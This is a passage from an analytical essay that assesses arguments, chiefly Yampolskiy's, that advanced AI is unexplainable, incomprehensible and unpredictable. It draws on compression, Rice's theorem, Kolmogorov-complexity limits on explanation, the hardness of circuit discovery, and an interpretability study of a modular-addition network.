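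An explanation can leave out contributing factors and still be accurate, depending on the system and on what the explanation claims. This is much harder to guarantee for a deep network, where the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, but Yampolskiy's example doesn't show that such a guarantee is impossible.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), host Lucas Perry objected that adults often give children simplified explanations that are still useful. Yampolskiy accepted that an explanation may be good enough if it omits only a last, unimportant variable, but said that a growing share of the decision goes unexplained as the gap in intelligence widens. This worry is reasonable, but it makes unexplainability a matter of degree. The strict claim that advanced AI is unexplainable requires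 explanations to be 100 per cent accurate, a standard that hardly any explanation in medicine or history would meet.

### Strings that have no shorter version

Yampolskiy also makes a mathematical argument, in which he compares explaining a decision to lossless compression. A computer stores a model and its data as a string of zeros and ones. Lossless compression replaces a string with a shorter one from which a computer can recover the original exactly, but no method can shorten every string.

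The proof only requires counting. There are eight strings of three digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string. Two originals can't share a short version, because the computer could not reliably recover both from it, so at least one of the eight has no shorter version. In general there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ digits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones. By the same reasoning, any given method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more, so most strings can't be shortened much.

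This doesn't show that any given trained network is an incompressible string. Almost all strings as long as a novel are incompressible gibberish, yet ordinary software can shrink an actual novel to less than half its size. Like the letters in a novel, the weights of a trained network are not chosen at random.

Some networks are certainly compressible. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned by playing against itself and used no human games. In principle, one could reproduce its weights from the rules of the game, the training program and the number that seeds its random choices, which together are far shorter than the weights. But reading them would not show anyone why AlphaZero gave up a bishop, so a short description of the weights does not necessarily explain the decisions.

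Yampolskiy himself requires an explanation to preserve only the information *relevant to the decision*, which may be a small part of the whole string. The phrase "the distance between two numbers" is enough to explain the toy network, although nobody could recover its six weights from those words. Finding out whether a particular large network has such an explanation would take more exact theorems and research on the network itself.

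Yampolskiy considers the possibility that an AI might make only decisions it can explain. He replies that it would then sometimes pass over the best decision, which could also be dangerous. That is possible, but how much worse its decisions would be depends on the task. Rudin's work suggests that for well-organised data such as loan records, the difference is often small.

### Quantum physics for a four-year-old

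Yampolskiy starts his argument for incomprehensibility with differences between people. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for applicants to American graduate schools, those who want to study mathematical sciences average 163 and those who want to study history average 148. He takes this as a sign that harder subjects demand more cognitive ability. The gap between adults and children is wider, and parents cope with it by telling a child, for example, that the stork brings babies. The gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult could be wider still. Yampolskiy thinks a scientist could more easily explain quantum physics to a severely disadvantaged four-year-old than a superintelligence could explain itself to that adult.

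He suggests that the barrier might lie at an IQ of 250, since nobody has ever scored that on an intelligence test and any concept that required a higher IQ would be beyond everyone. This misuses the scale, which ranks people against one another, with the average at 100 and usually 15 points to a standard deviation. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve means about one person in $10^{23}$. The absence of such a person follows from how psychologists construct the scale and is no evidence that there are concepts only such a person could grasp.

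The GRE scores are weak evidence too, because future mathematicians have usually spent years practising mathematics. Still, the comparison with children is somewhat persuasive. Nobody has taught a dog algebra, and nobody has proved that human brains have no limit on what they can understand.

In a separate argument, Yampolskiy holds that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. For example, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Proofs can be too long for anyone to follow, so explanations can be too. If the program's opponent has three possible replies at each of 11 turns, the complete proof covers 177,147 lines of play. Yampolskiy adds that by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some true statements of arithmetic have no proof (within any given consistent system of axioms), and concludes that some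 decisions have no explanation at all.

Explaining why a system made a decision is different from proving that the decision was right. A bank's network may refuse a good customer because of an error in her records. No proof shows that the refusal was correct, but the error explains it accurately. Gödel's theorem does not show that decisions are unexplainable either. A program that reaches a decision does so in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the program gives this output for this input. Such a record always exists, though it may be far too long to read. Yampolskiy concedes that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning.

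He also argues that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Writing and tools make a large difference, however. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but most schoolchildren can do it on paper. Mathematicians name a long construction and then treat it as one item. A chess teacher can similarly summarise the 177,147 lines if the king is trapped in the corner and every defence loses to the same threat. Yampolskiy granted in the interview that writing, computers and narrow AI programs help people do more, but he expected a significant gap to remain.

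Teaching also affects what people can understand. Some of the best physicists of the early twentieth century took decades to work out quantum mechanics, and undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. Yampolskiy agrees that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. Experiments can test how far people can learn ideas that machines came up with.

None of these aids helps with an account made of billions of separate facts that fit no larger pattern. This is unexplainability again, because the obstacle is the lack of a short account. Incomprehensibility in the stricter sense would require a reasonably short, accurate account that well-taught people with good tools still could not follow. Yampolskiy gives no example of such an account.

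### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

The companion paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), defines unpredictability as our inability to foresee, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if we know the goals. Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

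The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. An engineer who has a chess program can run a second copy with the same settings and random numbers, give it the same position and read off the move before the original plays it. Her prediction will be right every time, even if she doesn't know the rules of chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the engineer and her copy together are as smart as the program. That is true, but it removes the contradiction, because a superintelligence is defined as smarter than any person, not as smarter than any person with a computer.

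Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives a more careful version of the argument that advanced AI is unpredictable. It says only that programmers who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A reader commented that one could still work through all the program's calculations on paper. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one a second would need more than six years to match one second of its search. So the argument does hold for unaided people who have to predict the moves in a reasonable time.

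Running a copy takes as much computing as running the original, and the copy needs the same inputs. The engineer can find out how the program would respond to a given move, but not what it will play in next month's game, because she doesn't know what the opponent will do. If the system might do harm, she would also have to run the copy where it can't cause any.

The proof has a further gap, because it rules out only predicting *every* decision. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* is subtitled "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Some actions can be easy to predict. If a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers better than any person, but anyone can predict the last digit of its answer. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

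He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility". That would follow only if safety required foreseeing every action. People can know that all of a system's actions will have a certain property without knowing which actions it will take. For example, if a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves, its programmers can be certain that it will never make an illegal one.

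Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to close this gap in an essay on AI safety. They agree that nobody needs to predict every output, but say that people do need to predict whether a system's behaviour will stay within acceptable bounds. They think this may be impossible too if the system is highly intelligent. They argue that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If there were a simple method for predicting whether the system will behave safely, the system could apply it to itself and know the outcome in advance, so they conclude that there can be no such method.

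The chess program is a counterexample here as well. It could check the proof that all its moves will be legal and still have to compute which move to make, so knowing one thing about the result of a deliberation doesn't make the deliberation unnecessary. The essay also accepts that an outside observer could in principle predict from someone's brain whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille, and that the argument doesn't apply to predictions that are only probable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that with stakes this high, a probable prediction needs a reliable margin of error, and that nobody knows how to provide one for such systems. This practical objection seems stronger than that argument.

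### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't settle

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "always answers with an even number". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard derivation of Rice's theorem from this result. Suppose that somebody had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it always gives an even answer. To find out whether program X stops on a given input, she could write a new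 program that first runs X on that input and, if X stops, answers every question with 2. The new program always gives an even answer if X stops, and never answers if X runs for ever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that anyone could read in a minute, though not even an expert could say whether it was safe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is therefore safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

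Several writers have applied undecidability results to AI. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They conclude that developers should design systems that are guaranteed to meet the standard and to always stop.

Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that settles the question for every arbitrary case, but doesn't rule out settling it for a particular one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of pocket calculators. No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator, but manufacturers still make calculators that work.

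When Perry asked about such results, Yampolskiy raised the objection that engineers design AI systems and do not receive arbitrary code. He answered that in practice they do, since perhaps only one AI project in ten has a safety team and the rest just release what they have built. This uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem. Careless development may well produce programs that nobody has checked, but the theorem is about a method that has to work for every possible program, including those written to defeat it.

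A fixed network with bounded inputs is a much easier case in theory. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the toy network accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 255, it has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all in a moment. A language model that reads up to 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 also has finitely many possible inputs, but more than $10^{5000}$ of them. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking them all, but doing so would take far too much computation.

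A time limit has a similar effect. Yampolskiy warned that someone who watches a program for ten minutes can't rule out that it will turn harmful in the eleventh, which is true unless the operators switch it off after ten. Pérez-Acle proves that with a time limit, every such question has a method that always answers it correctly, but that for some programs any such method must take nearly as long as running them to the limit. These hard cases seem to be unusual. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that unsafe ones rarely ran for long before their first violation, and that the main difficulty comes from programs designed to deceive the checker. A trained network is neither random nor written to deceive a checker, so the simulations are little guide to how hard it would be to check one.

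A language model working as an agent can in principle carry out any computation if it can run repeatedly and store notes outside itself, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Without a limit on its running time or memory, we can no longer check it by trying every possibility. Even so, Rice's theorem does not imply that any particular agent is impossible to check.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

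The idea behind Yampolskiy's argument about prediction comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge found it impossible to write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than its author. Vinge's principle, as Arbital states it, is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making the same moves. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves.

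Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would probably win, even though they could not predict its moves. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a hypothetical player called RandomBlue. If an observer has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose, she gives each a probability of 5 per cent, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Her forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. She would suspect that a strange move by Deep Blue had a purpose she had missed, but assume that the same move by RandomBlue was a blunder.

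She is confident in the result because she knows Deep Blue's goal, which its programmers specified in the rule it uses to compare positions. Nobody writes such a rule for a trained network. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its record in the maze would be the same whether it had learned to solve mazes or to seek out red, but in the second case it might start painting the floor if someone gave it red paint.

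Knowing the goal may also not be enough. Yampolskiy notes that there are many ways to reach any goal, most of them with harmful side effects. This hardly matters in chess, because every legal route to checkmate is harmless. Yudkowsky (2015) makes a related point about a novice playing a strong chess program in *Cognitive uncontainability*. She can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows that it won't knock the board over. Her confidence rests on what the program is able to do, and she would have much less reason for confidence with a system that can spend money or run other programs.

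Vinge had drawn a more sweeping conclusion, that the future after superhuman intelligence arrives lies behind an opaque wall. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited several thinkers to comment, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Two of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, rejected the claim that nothing would be predictable, and Yampolskiy quotes both at length.

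Bostrom thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economics would allow some predictions about their behavior. And since people would build the first one, they could influence its values, which would shape the world. There might then be only a few likely futures, one for each set of values its makers were likely to have.

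Nielsen pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. It only has to give some possible futures a higher probability than others, as people could before the 1996 American presidential election, when Bill Clinton was the clear favourite. The laws of physics also rule some things out for any intelligence, probably including sending signals faster than light.

Nielsen's point seems correct, and it refutes the claim that we could know nothing. But it rules out few of the things people fear from AI, because the laws of physics permit almost all of them. Bostrom's predictions are more informative but less certain. His prediction about values assumes that the builders give the system the values they intend, and he allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this. Finney (1998), who took part in the same discussion, compared people to ants, which can predict some aspects of human behaviour.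 An ant may correctly predict that people who eat outdoors leave crumbs without knowing that people also buy insecticide.

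## Whether a short and fully faithful explanation can exist

Yampolskiy's strict claim about unexplainable systems depends on how simple an accurate account can be, but he gives no measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is one such measure, and two recent papers use it to prove limits on how short a complete explanation can be. Their proofs are mostly sound, but they show less about real networks than the papers' conclusions suggest. Even if a short explanation exists, nobody may be able to find it, or there might be several that contradict one another.

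### Two strings of two million digits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is at most a few hundred bits. A second string records two million coin tosses. Yampolskiy borrows a counting argument which shows that hardly any string of that length has a much shorter program. The shortest program for the second string therefore almost certainly contains the whole string, so its complexity is about two million bits.

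Something that looks irregular can still have a short, exact description. For example, the first two million binary digits of pi seem as irregular as coin tosses, but a short program calculates them.

The choice of programming language has a limited effect on an object's measured complexity. Adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so the two measurements differ by at most the translator's length. That difference hardly matters for two million coin tosses, but it can matter a great deal for an object whose complexity is only a few hundred bits.

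A network's behaviour also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the network for every input. If a network with a billion weights computed the distance between two numbers perfectly, its behaviour would be exactly as complex as that of the six-weight toy network.

### Rao's gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. According to the paper's "complexity gap theorem", an explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. That is a contradiction, because it is shorter than the shortest program for the model.

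This is correct and follows almost directly from the definition. But the comparison is between the explanation and the shortest program for the network's behaviour, and nobody knows how long that program is for a large network. So it doesn't show that any particular network lacks a short and complete explanation.

The theorem also leaves open how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. Suppose that the toy network accepts whole numbers from 0 to 255, which makes 65,536 possible pairs, and that somebody replaces its answers for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs with random wrong ones. The phrase "the distance between two numbers" takes up 256 bits at 8 bits per character, and it is still right for 98.5 per cent of the pairs. A completely accurate explanation must also list the exceptions, which takes about 15,000 bits even in the most compact form because they follow no pattern. Nearly all of that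 explanation therefore describes roughly 1.5 per cent of the pairs.

The extreme case is a function whose outputs are all random. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million possible cases, each assigned a yes or no at random. Rao's argument shows that any explanation of up to 180,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of these cases. The paper states this for explanations nearly as long as the full list of outputs. That can't be right, because someone could store three quarters of the list, guess the rest and be wrong only about an eighth of the time.

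A trained network that does well on new examples has picked up some pattern. It could not do well on those examples if the function it was learning were random, because a random function's outputs in some cases tell us nothing about its outputs in others. The pattern may still take billions of bits to write down.

### Explaining one region at a time

Rao also proves that an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler than a complete one. A loan applicant, for example, doesn't need an explanation of the bank's network that covers every other applicant. The result applies to functions whose output changes by at most $Lr$ when the inputs move by a distance $r$, for some fixed $L$. If the explanation is allowed an error of up to $\delta$ and the region reaches no further than $\delta/L$ from its centre, the explanation can be a single number, the output at the centre.

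A network might turn ten facts about an applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a score. If $L$ is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, Rao's method for explaining the whole function must divide each scale into 16 equal steps and store one score for each combination, which makes $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion, scores. But a single score is enough to explain the function only for applicants within a distance of 0.1 from one particular person.

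This method needs the trillion, but not every such function does. The average of ten numbers also changes slowly enough to qualify, and the phrase "the average of the ten numbers" describes it completely. Rao states a minimum complexity for all functions of this kind, but it can't hold for all of them, because a function that always gives the same answer also qualifies.

The result about regions has a similar problem, because the paper states it for regions of any size. The proof divides larger regions into small parts and describes a program that finds the right part and returns its score, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to store the scores. If the result held for every size, the region could grow until it included all possible applicants, and every slowly changing function would have a short explanation. So the proof works only for regions where a single score is enough. Even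 then, an explanation such as "People very like you score about 0.3" may be accurate, but it doesn't tell the applicant what counted against her.

### An inequality for AI systems

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation with how well the system performs. They define a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wants. In slightly simpler notation, their result is

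$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_X + 2\log_2(\ell_X+1)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y\mid X)\right] + c$$

Here $X$ is an input and $Y$ is its correct output, such as a question and its answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the cases that arise when the system is used.

The first term measures performance. $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the system gives to the correct output, and the negative logarithm converts it to bits, a measure that machine-learning researchers call log-perplexity. A system that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0, so lower is better. In the second term, $\ell_X$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to $X$. The logarithm next to it is a small correction. On the right, $C(Y\mid X)$ is the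 length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the case.

The proof uses a standard method of coding. If two people know the probabilities of all possible messages, they can agree on short codes for the likely ones. For four messages with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes could be 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the length of each code is the negative base-2 logarithm of its message's probability. A program that contains a decoder, the explanation of the AI system and the code for the correct output can calculate the probabilities from the explanation, use them to read the code, and print the output. Its length is roughly the first two terms of the inequality plus a fixed amount for the decoder. (The logarithmic correction covers marking where the explanation ends.) Since $C(Y\mid X)$ is the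 length of the *shortest* program that prints the output, it can't be greater than the length of this one.

Suppose the correct answer to a question has a complexity of 5,000 bits and the system gives it a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so that the first term is 1,000. Leaving out the constant, a completely faithful explanation must have at least 3,977 bits, or about 500 characters. If a worse system gives the same answer a probability of only $2^{-4000}$, the minimum falls to 981 bits. A better system therefore needs a longer explanation, provided the answers are complex.

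Complexity that nobody could predict doesn't require a longer explanation. If the task is to imitate 1,000 coin tosses, a typical output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible system gives it a probability of only $2^{-1000}$, which is 1,000 bits of improbability. The complexity and the improbability cancel, so "it tosses a fair coin" can be a complete explanation. The inequality rules out a short explanation only where a system has learned to predict something that has no short description.

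### How much the inequality rules out

Suzuki and Wang call their result a "quadrilemma" because a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand and complete faithfulness can't all occur together. Since we usually can't change the environment and don't want to give up performance or understanding, they conclude that we should give up complete faithfulness.

For short outputs, though, the minimum length that the inequality sets for an explanation is small. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, because a program can contain the output itself. If a bank's network answers only yes or no, $C(Y\mid X)$ is about one bit plus a constant, so the inequality sets no useful minimum. For an answer of 500 words, the minimum is at most roughly 2,800 characters, which most people can read in a few minutes. Suzuki and Wang don't discuss this.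 They do note that an explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input, but this never raises the minimum much above the length of the longest single output.

They also point out that one can count a network's internal activations as part of its output. In the Llama model with 80 layers, that would add more than 650,000 numbers for each word fragment. The inequality could then require a far longer explanation, but nobody knows whether the activations are complex enough for that.

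The same proof gives a stronger result for a whole system if we treat many questions as one long input. Suppose a model has memorised a million people's phone numbers, each made of ten random digits. One number has a complexity of about 33 bits, so together they have about 33 million bits. Any completely faithful explanation of this model has to be about that long, because a much shorter one would let somebody compress the numbers further than is possible.

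This limit is real, but it is hard to see a model that has memorised a phone book as mysterious. We know how it works if we know that it looks up the name, although nobody could calculate a single phone number from that explanation. The explanation therefore fails Suzuki and Wang's test, which requires it to reproduce every output. In Yampolskiy's terms, the phone-book model is unexplainable but not incomprehensible. Much of what a language model does may consist of similar memorised detail.

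How long an explanation must be also depends on what the reader already knows. A person who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can work out every word from the explanation "it recites *Hamlet*", but somebody who has never heard of the play needs the full text. In the theorem, this background knowledge is part of the interpreter, and the constant $c$ accounts for the interpreter's length. If the interpreter contained a gigabyte of knowledge, or 8 billion bits, we could conclude nothing from the inequality about outputs with complexity below 8 billion bits.

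Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read non-fiction day and night for a year would take in about 4 billion bits. A model with a billion 16-bit weights, which is small by current standards, would take four years to read at that rate. They also cite the record for memorising digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

These figures show that the list of weights, which is one complete explanation, is too long for anyone to use. To rule out a shorter one, we would need to know how complex the tasks are, and according to the paper there is little hope of calculating that. As evidence that the complexity is high, Suzuki and Wang note that computers wrote poor text until very large models came along. This argument is reasonable, and together with the amount of memorised fact in language models, it makes a short and *complete* explanation of a chatbot very unlikely. It is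 weaker evidence about networks with narrow tasks.

### Whether anyone could find it

Even if a short explanation exists, no general method can find the shortest one. If a 10,000-bit program could calculate the complexity of any string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it, a slightly longer program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that string's complexity would then be at most slightly over 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that a short explanation exists by finding one, but if they fail to find one, they usually can't prove that there is none.

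In practice, researchers look for something more modest. In mechanistic interpretability, they use a network's weights and internal activity to work out the procedure it carries out. They usually start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do what the whole network does on some task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in ordinary layered networks.

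In the simplest version of the problem, we are given a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within the limit that produces the same output as the whole network on that input. We can check any proposed circuit quickly by running it, but even 100 neurons can form about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give us a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether such methods exist for all these problems is the open question of P versus NP.

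Finding a circuit that matches the network for *every* input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may involve an enormous number of inputs. Complexity theorists put this problem in a higher class, called $\Sigma_2^p$. It would still have a fast solution if P equaled NP, so the claim that it has none also rests on the assumption that P does not equal NP.

Several versions of circuit discovery appear to stay hard even when some part of the problem, such as the circuit, is small. Suppose we want a circuit of 10 neurons in a network with a million. Trying every combination would take about $10^{60}$ steps. A method whose time grew steeply with the size of the circuit but only in proportion to the size of the network, say as $2^{10}$ times a million, would take about a billion. Problems that can be solved by methods of this second kind belong to a class called FPT. Adolfi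 and colleagues show that several versions of circuit discovery are W[1]-hard, even with limits on such features as depth. This means that no such method exists for them if FPT and W[1] are different classes, which is a stronger assumption than that P and NP are different.

| What nobody could do in general | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shortest program for any given behaviour | None | Proved outright |
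| Quickly find a circuit of limited size that matches the network on one input | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Quickly find one that matches it on every input | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Do this efficiently just because a feature such as depth is small | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, but with less support since October 2026 |

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The failed assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, can't be solved in less than exponential time, so that adding a certain number of variables always doubles the work. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose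 core algorithm an internal Claude model found.

The hypothesis implied that FPT and W[1] are different, which was one reason to believe that they are. They may still be different without it, because their being different doesn't imply the hypothesis. The theorems about circuits also remain correct, since they state only what follows if FPT and W[1] are different. The results that rest on P ≠ NP don't depend on the hypothesis. But people believed all three assumptions for much the same reason, which is that decades of work had produced no fast algorithms. That reasoning has now led to a wrong conclusion once, so it deserves somewhat less trust in the other two cases.

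The new algorithms don't make circuits easy to find either. They take less than exponential time, but more than polynomial time. Using one also requires translating the question about circuits into 3-SAT. A network with $n$ neurons can have around $n^2$ weights, and the translation may need at least as many variables. An algorithm that takes less than exponential time in $n^2$ may be no faster than trying all $2^n$ possible circuits.

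Like Rice's theorem, these hardness results concern methods that have to work for every network. Engineers routinely solve large NP-hard problems, such as scheduling, because the cases they meet have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks may have such structure too. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest problems that can be solved quickly. One is to find a circuit that gives the right output for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For a million neurons, this takes at most a million runs of the network. The circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

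### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that does everything the network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such a circuit would be the only one. They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

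Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network, each of which computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation, such as "both inputs are 1", that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a method and looking for it in the network. One method of computing XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, but through different intermediate steps. To test whether the network used a method, the researchers matched the method's steps to groups of neurons, changed those neurons' activations and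 compared the resulting output with what the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different matches.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from methods. (These figures exclude networks for which they found no explanation.) Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

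Counting every circuit in a much bigger network is impossible, but Méloux and colleagues checked the last few layers of one they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either none or at least 3,209.

The numbers partly reflect how lenient the tests are. A circuit passes if it can do the task alone, even if the full network also relies on neurons outside it. If a building can stand on any three of its four pillars, the correct account is that it has a pillar to spare, not that there are four rival theories of what holds it up. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard along these lines, under which an explanation must account for the network's whole state and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations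 would be enough, and in their experiments it did not single one out.

A stricter test may well remove many of the 45,543 readings, but it is less clear that only one would remain. The experiments also don't show how the problem carries over to large language models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it.

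Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics as a case in which rival accounts coexist. Physicists use both its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If a neural network also has several accurate explanations, whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to predict what the network will do can use any of them. But if she wants to stop it from doing something, she may disable one circuit and find that another still produces the behavior.

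### Explanations that leave things out

None of these results rules out a short explanation that is slightly wrong. A single error is enough to satisfy Rao's gap theorem. Suzuki and Wang consider only complete faithfulness and leave to later research how long a nearly faithful explanation must be. The toy network with 1,000 exceptions shows that a small loss of accuracy can sometimes make an explanation dozens of times shorter.

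An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. Suppose that every weight leading from an applicant's postcode into a bank's network is zero. "Changing only the postcode never changes the decision" is then true for every possible applicant, and an engineer can check it quickly, however complex the rest of the network is. Suzuki and Wang advise governments to assume that explanations of AI will continue to be unfaithful. It would be more accurate to say they will be incomplete. A regulator can accept a true statement that covers only the postcode, but not a false one.

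The law doesn't necessarily require a simple and exact account of everything a system does. The European ruling on credit scoring requires only a concise account of how the company used one customer's data. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error, and that some proposals are therefore impossible to satisfy. That may be true of a rule that requires a simple and exact account of the whole system.

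Rival explanations can all imply the fact that someone needs to know. The 45,543 readings of the XOR network differ in the roles they assign to neurons, but they all imply that the output depends on both inputs. If one input were a person's ethnicity, an inspector could report that the network uses it without deciding which reading is correct.

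## How much of real networks has been explained

Despite the limits on explaining networks in general, researchers can explain particular ones, and they have almost fully explained a few small networks. The most complete explanation is of a network that adds numbers the way people add hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to do the same with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 100 + 50 makes 37.

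### A network that adds by turning

Their main network had a single layer of the type that language models use, with 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions and eventually got nearly all the others right too. The researchers found that its weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased.

The waves come from turning each number into an angle. In the simplest version, 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. Together they make 150/113, which is one full turn and 37/113 of another. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the result is the angle for 37.

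The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the angles for the inputs $a$ and $b$ with identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

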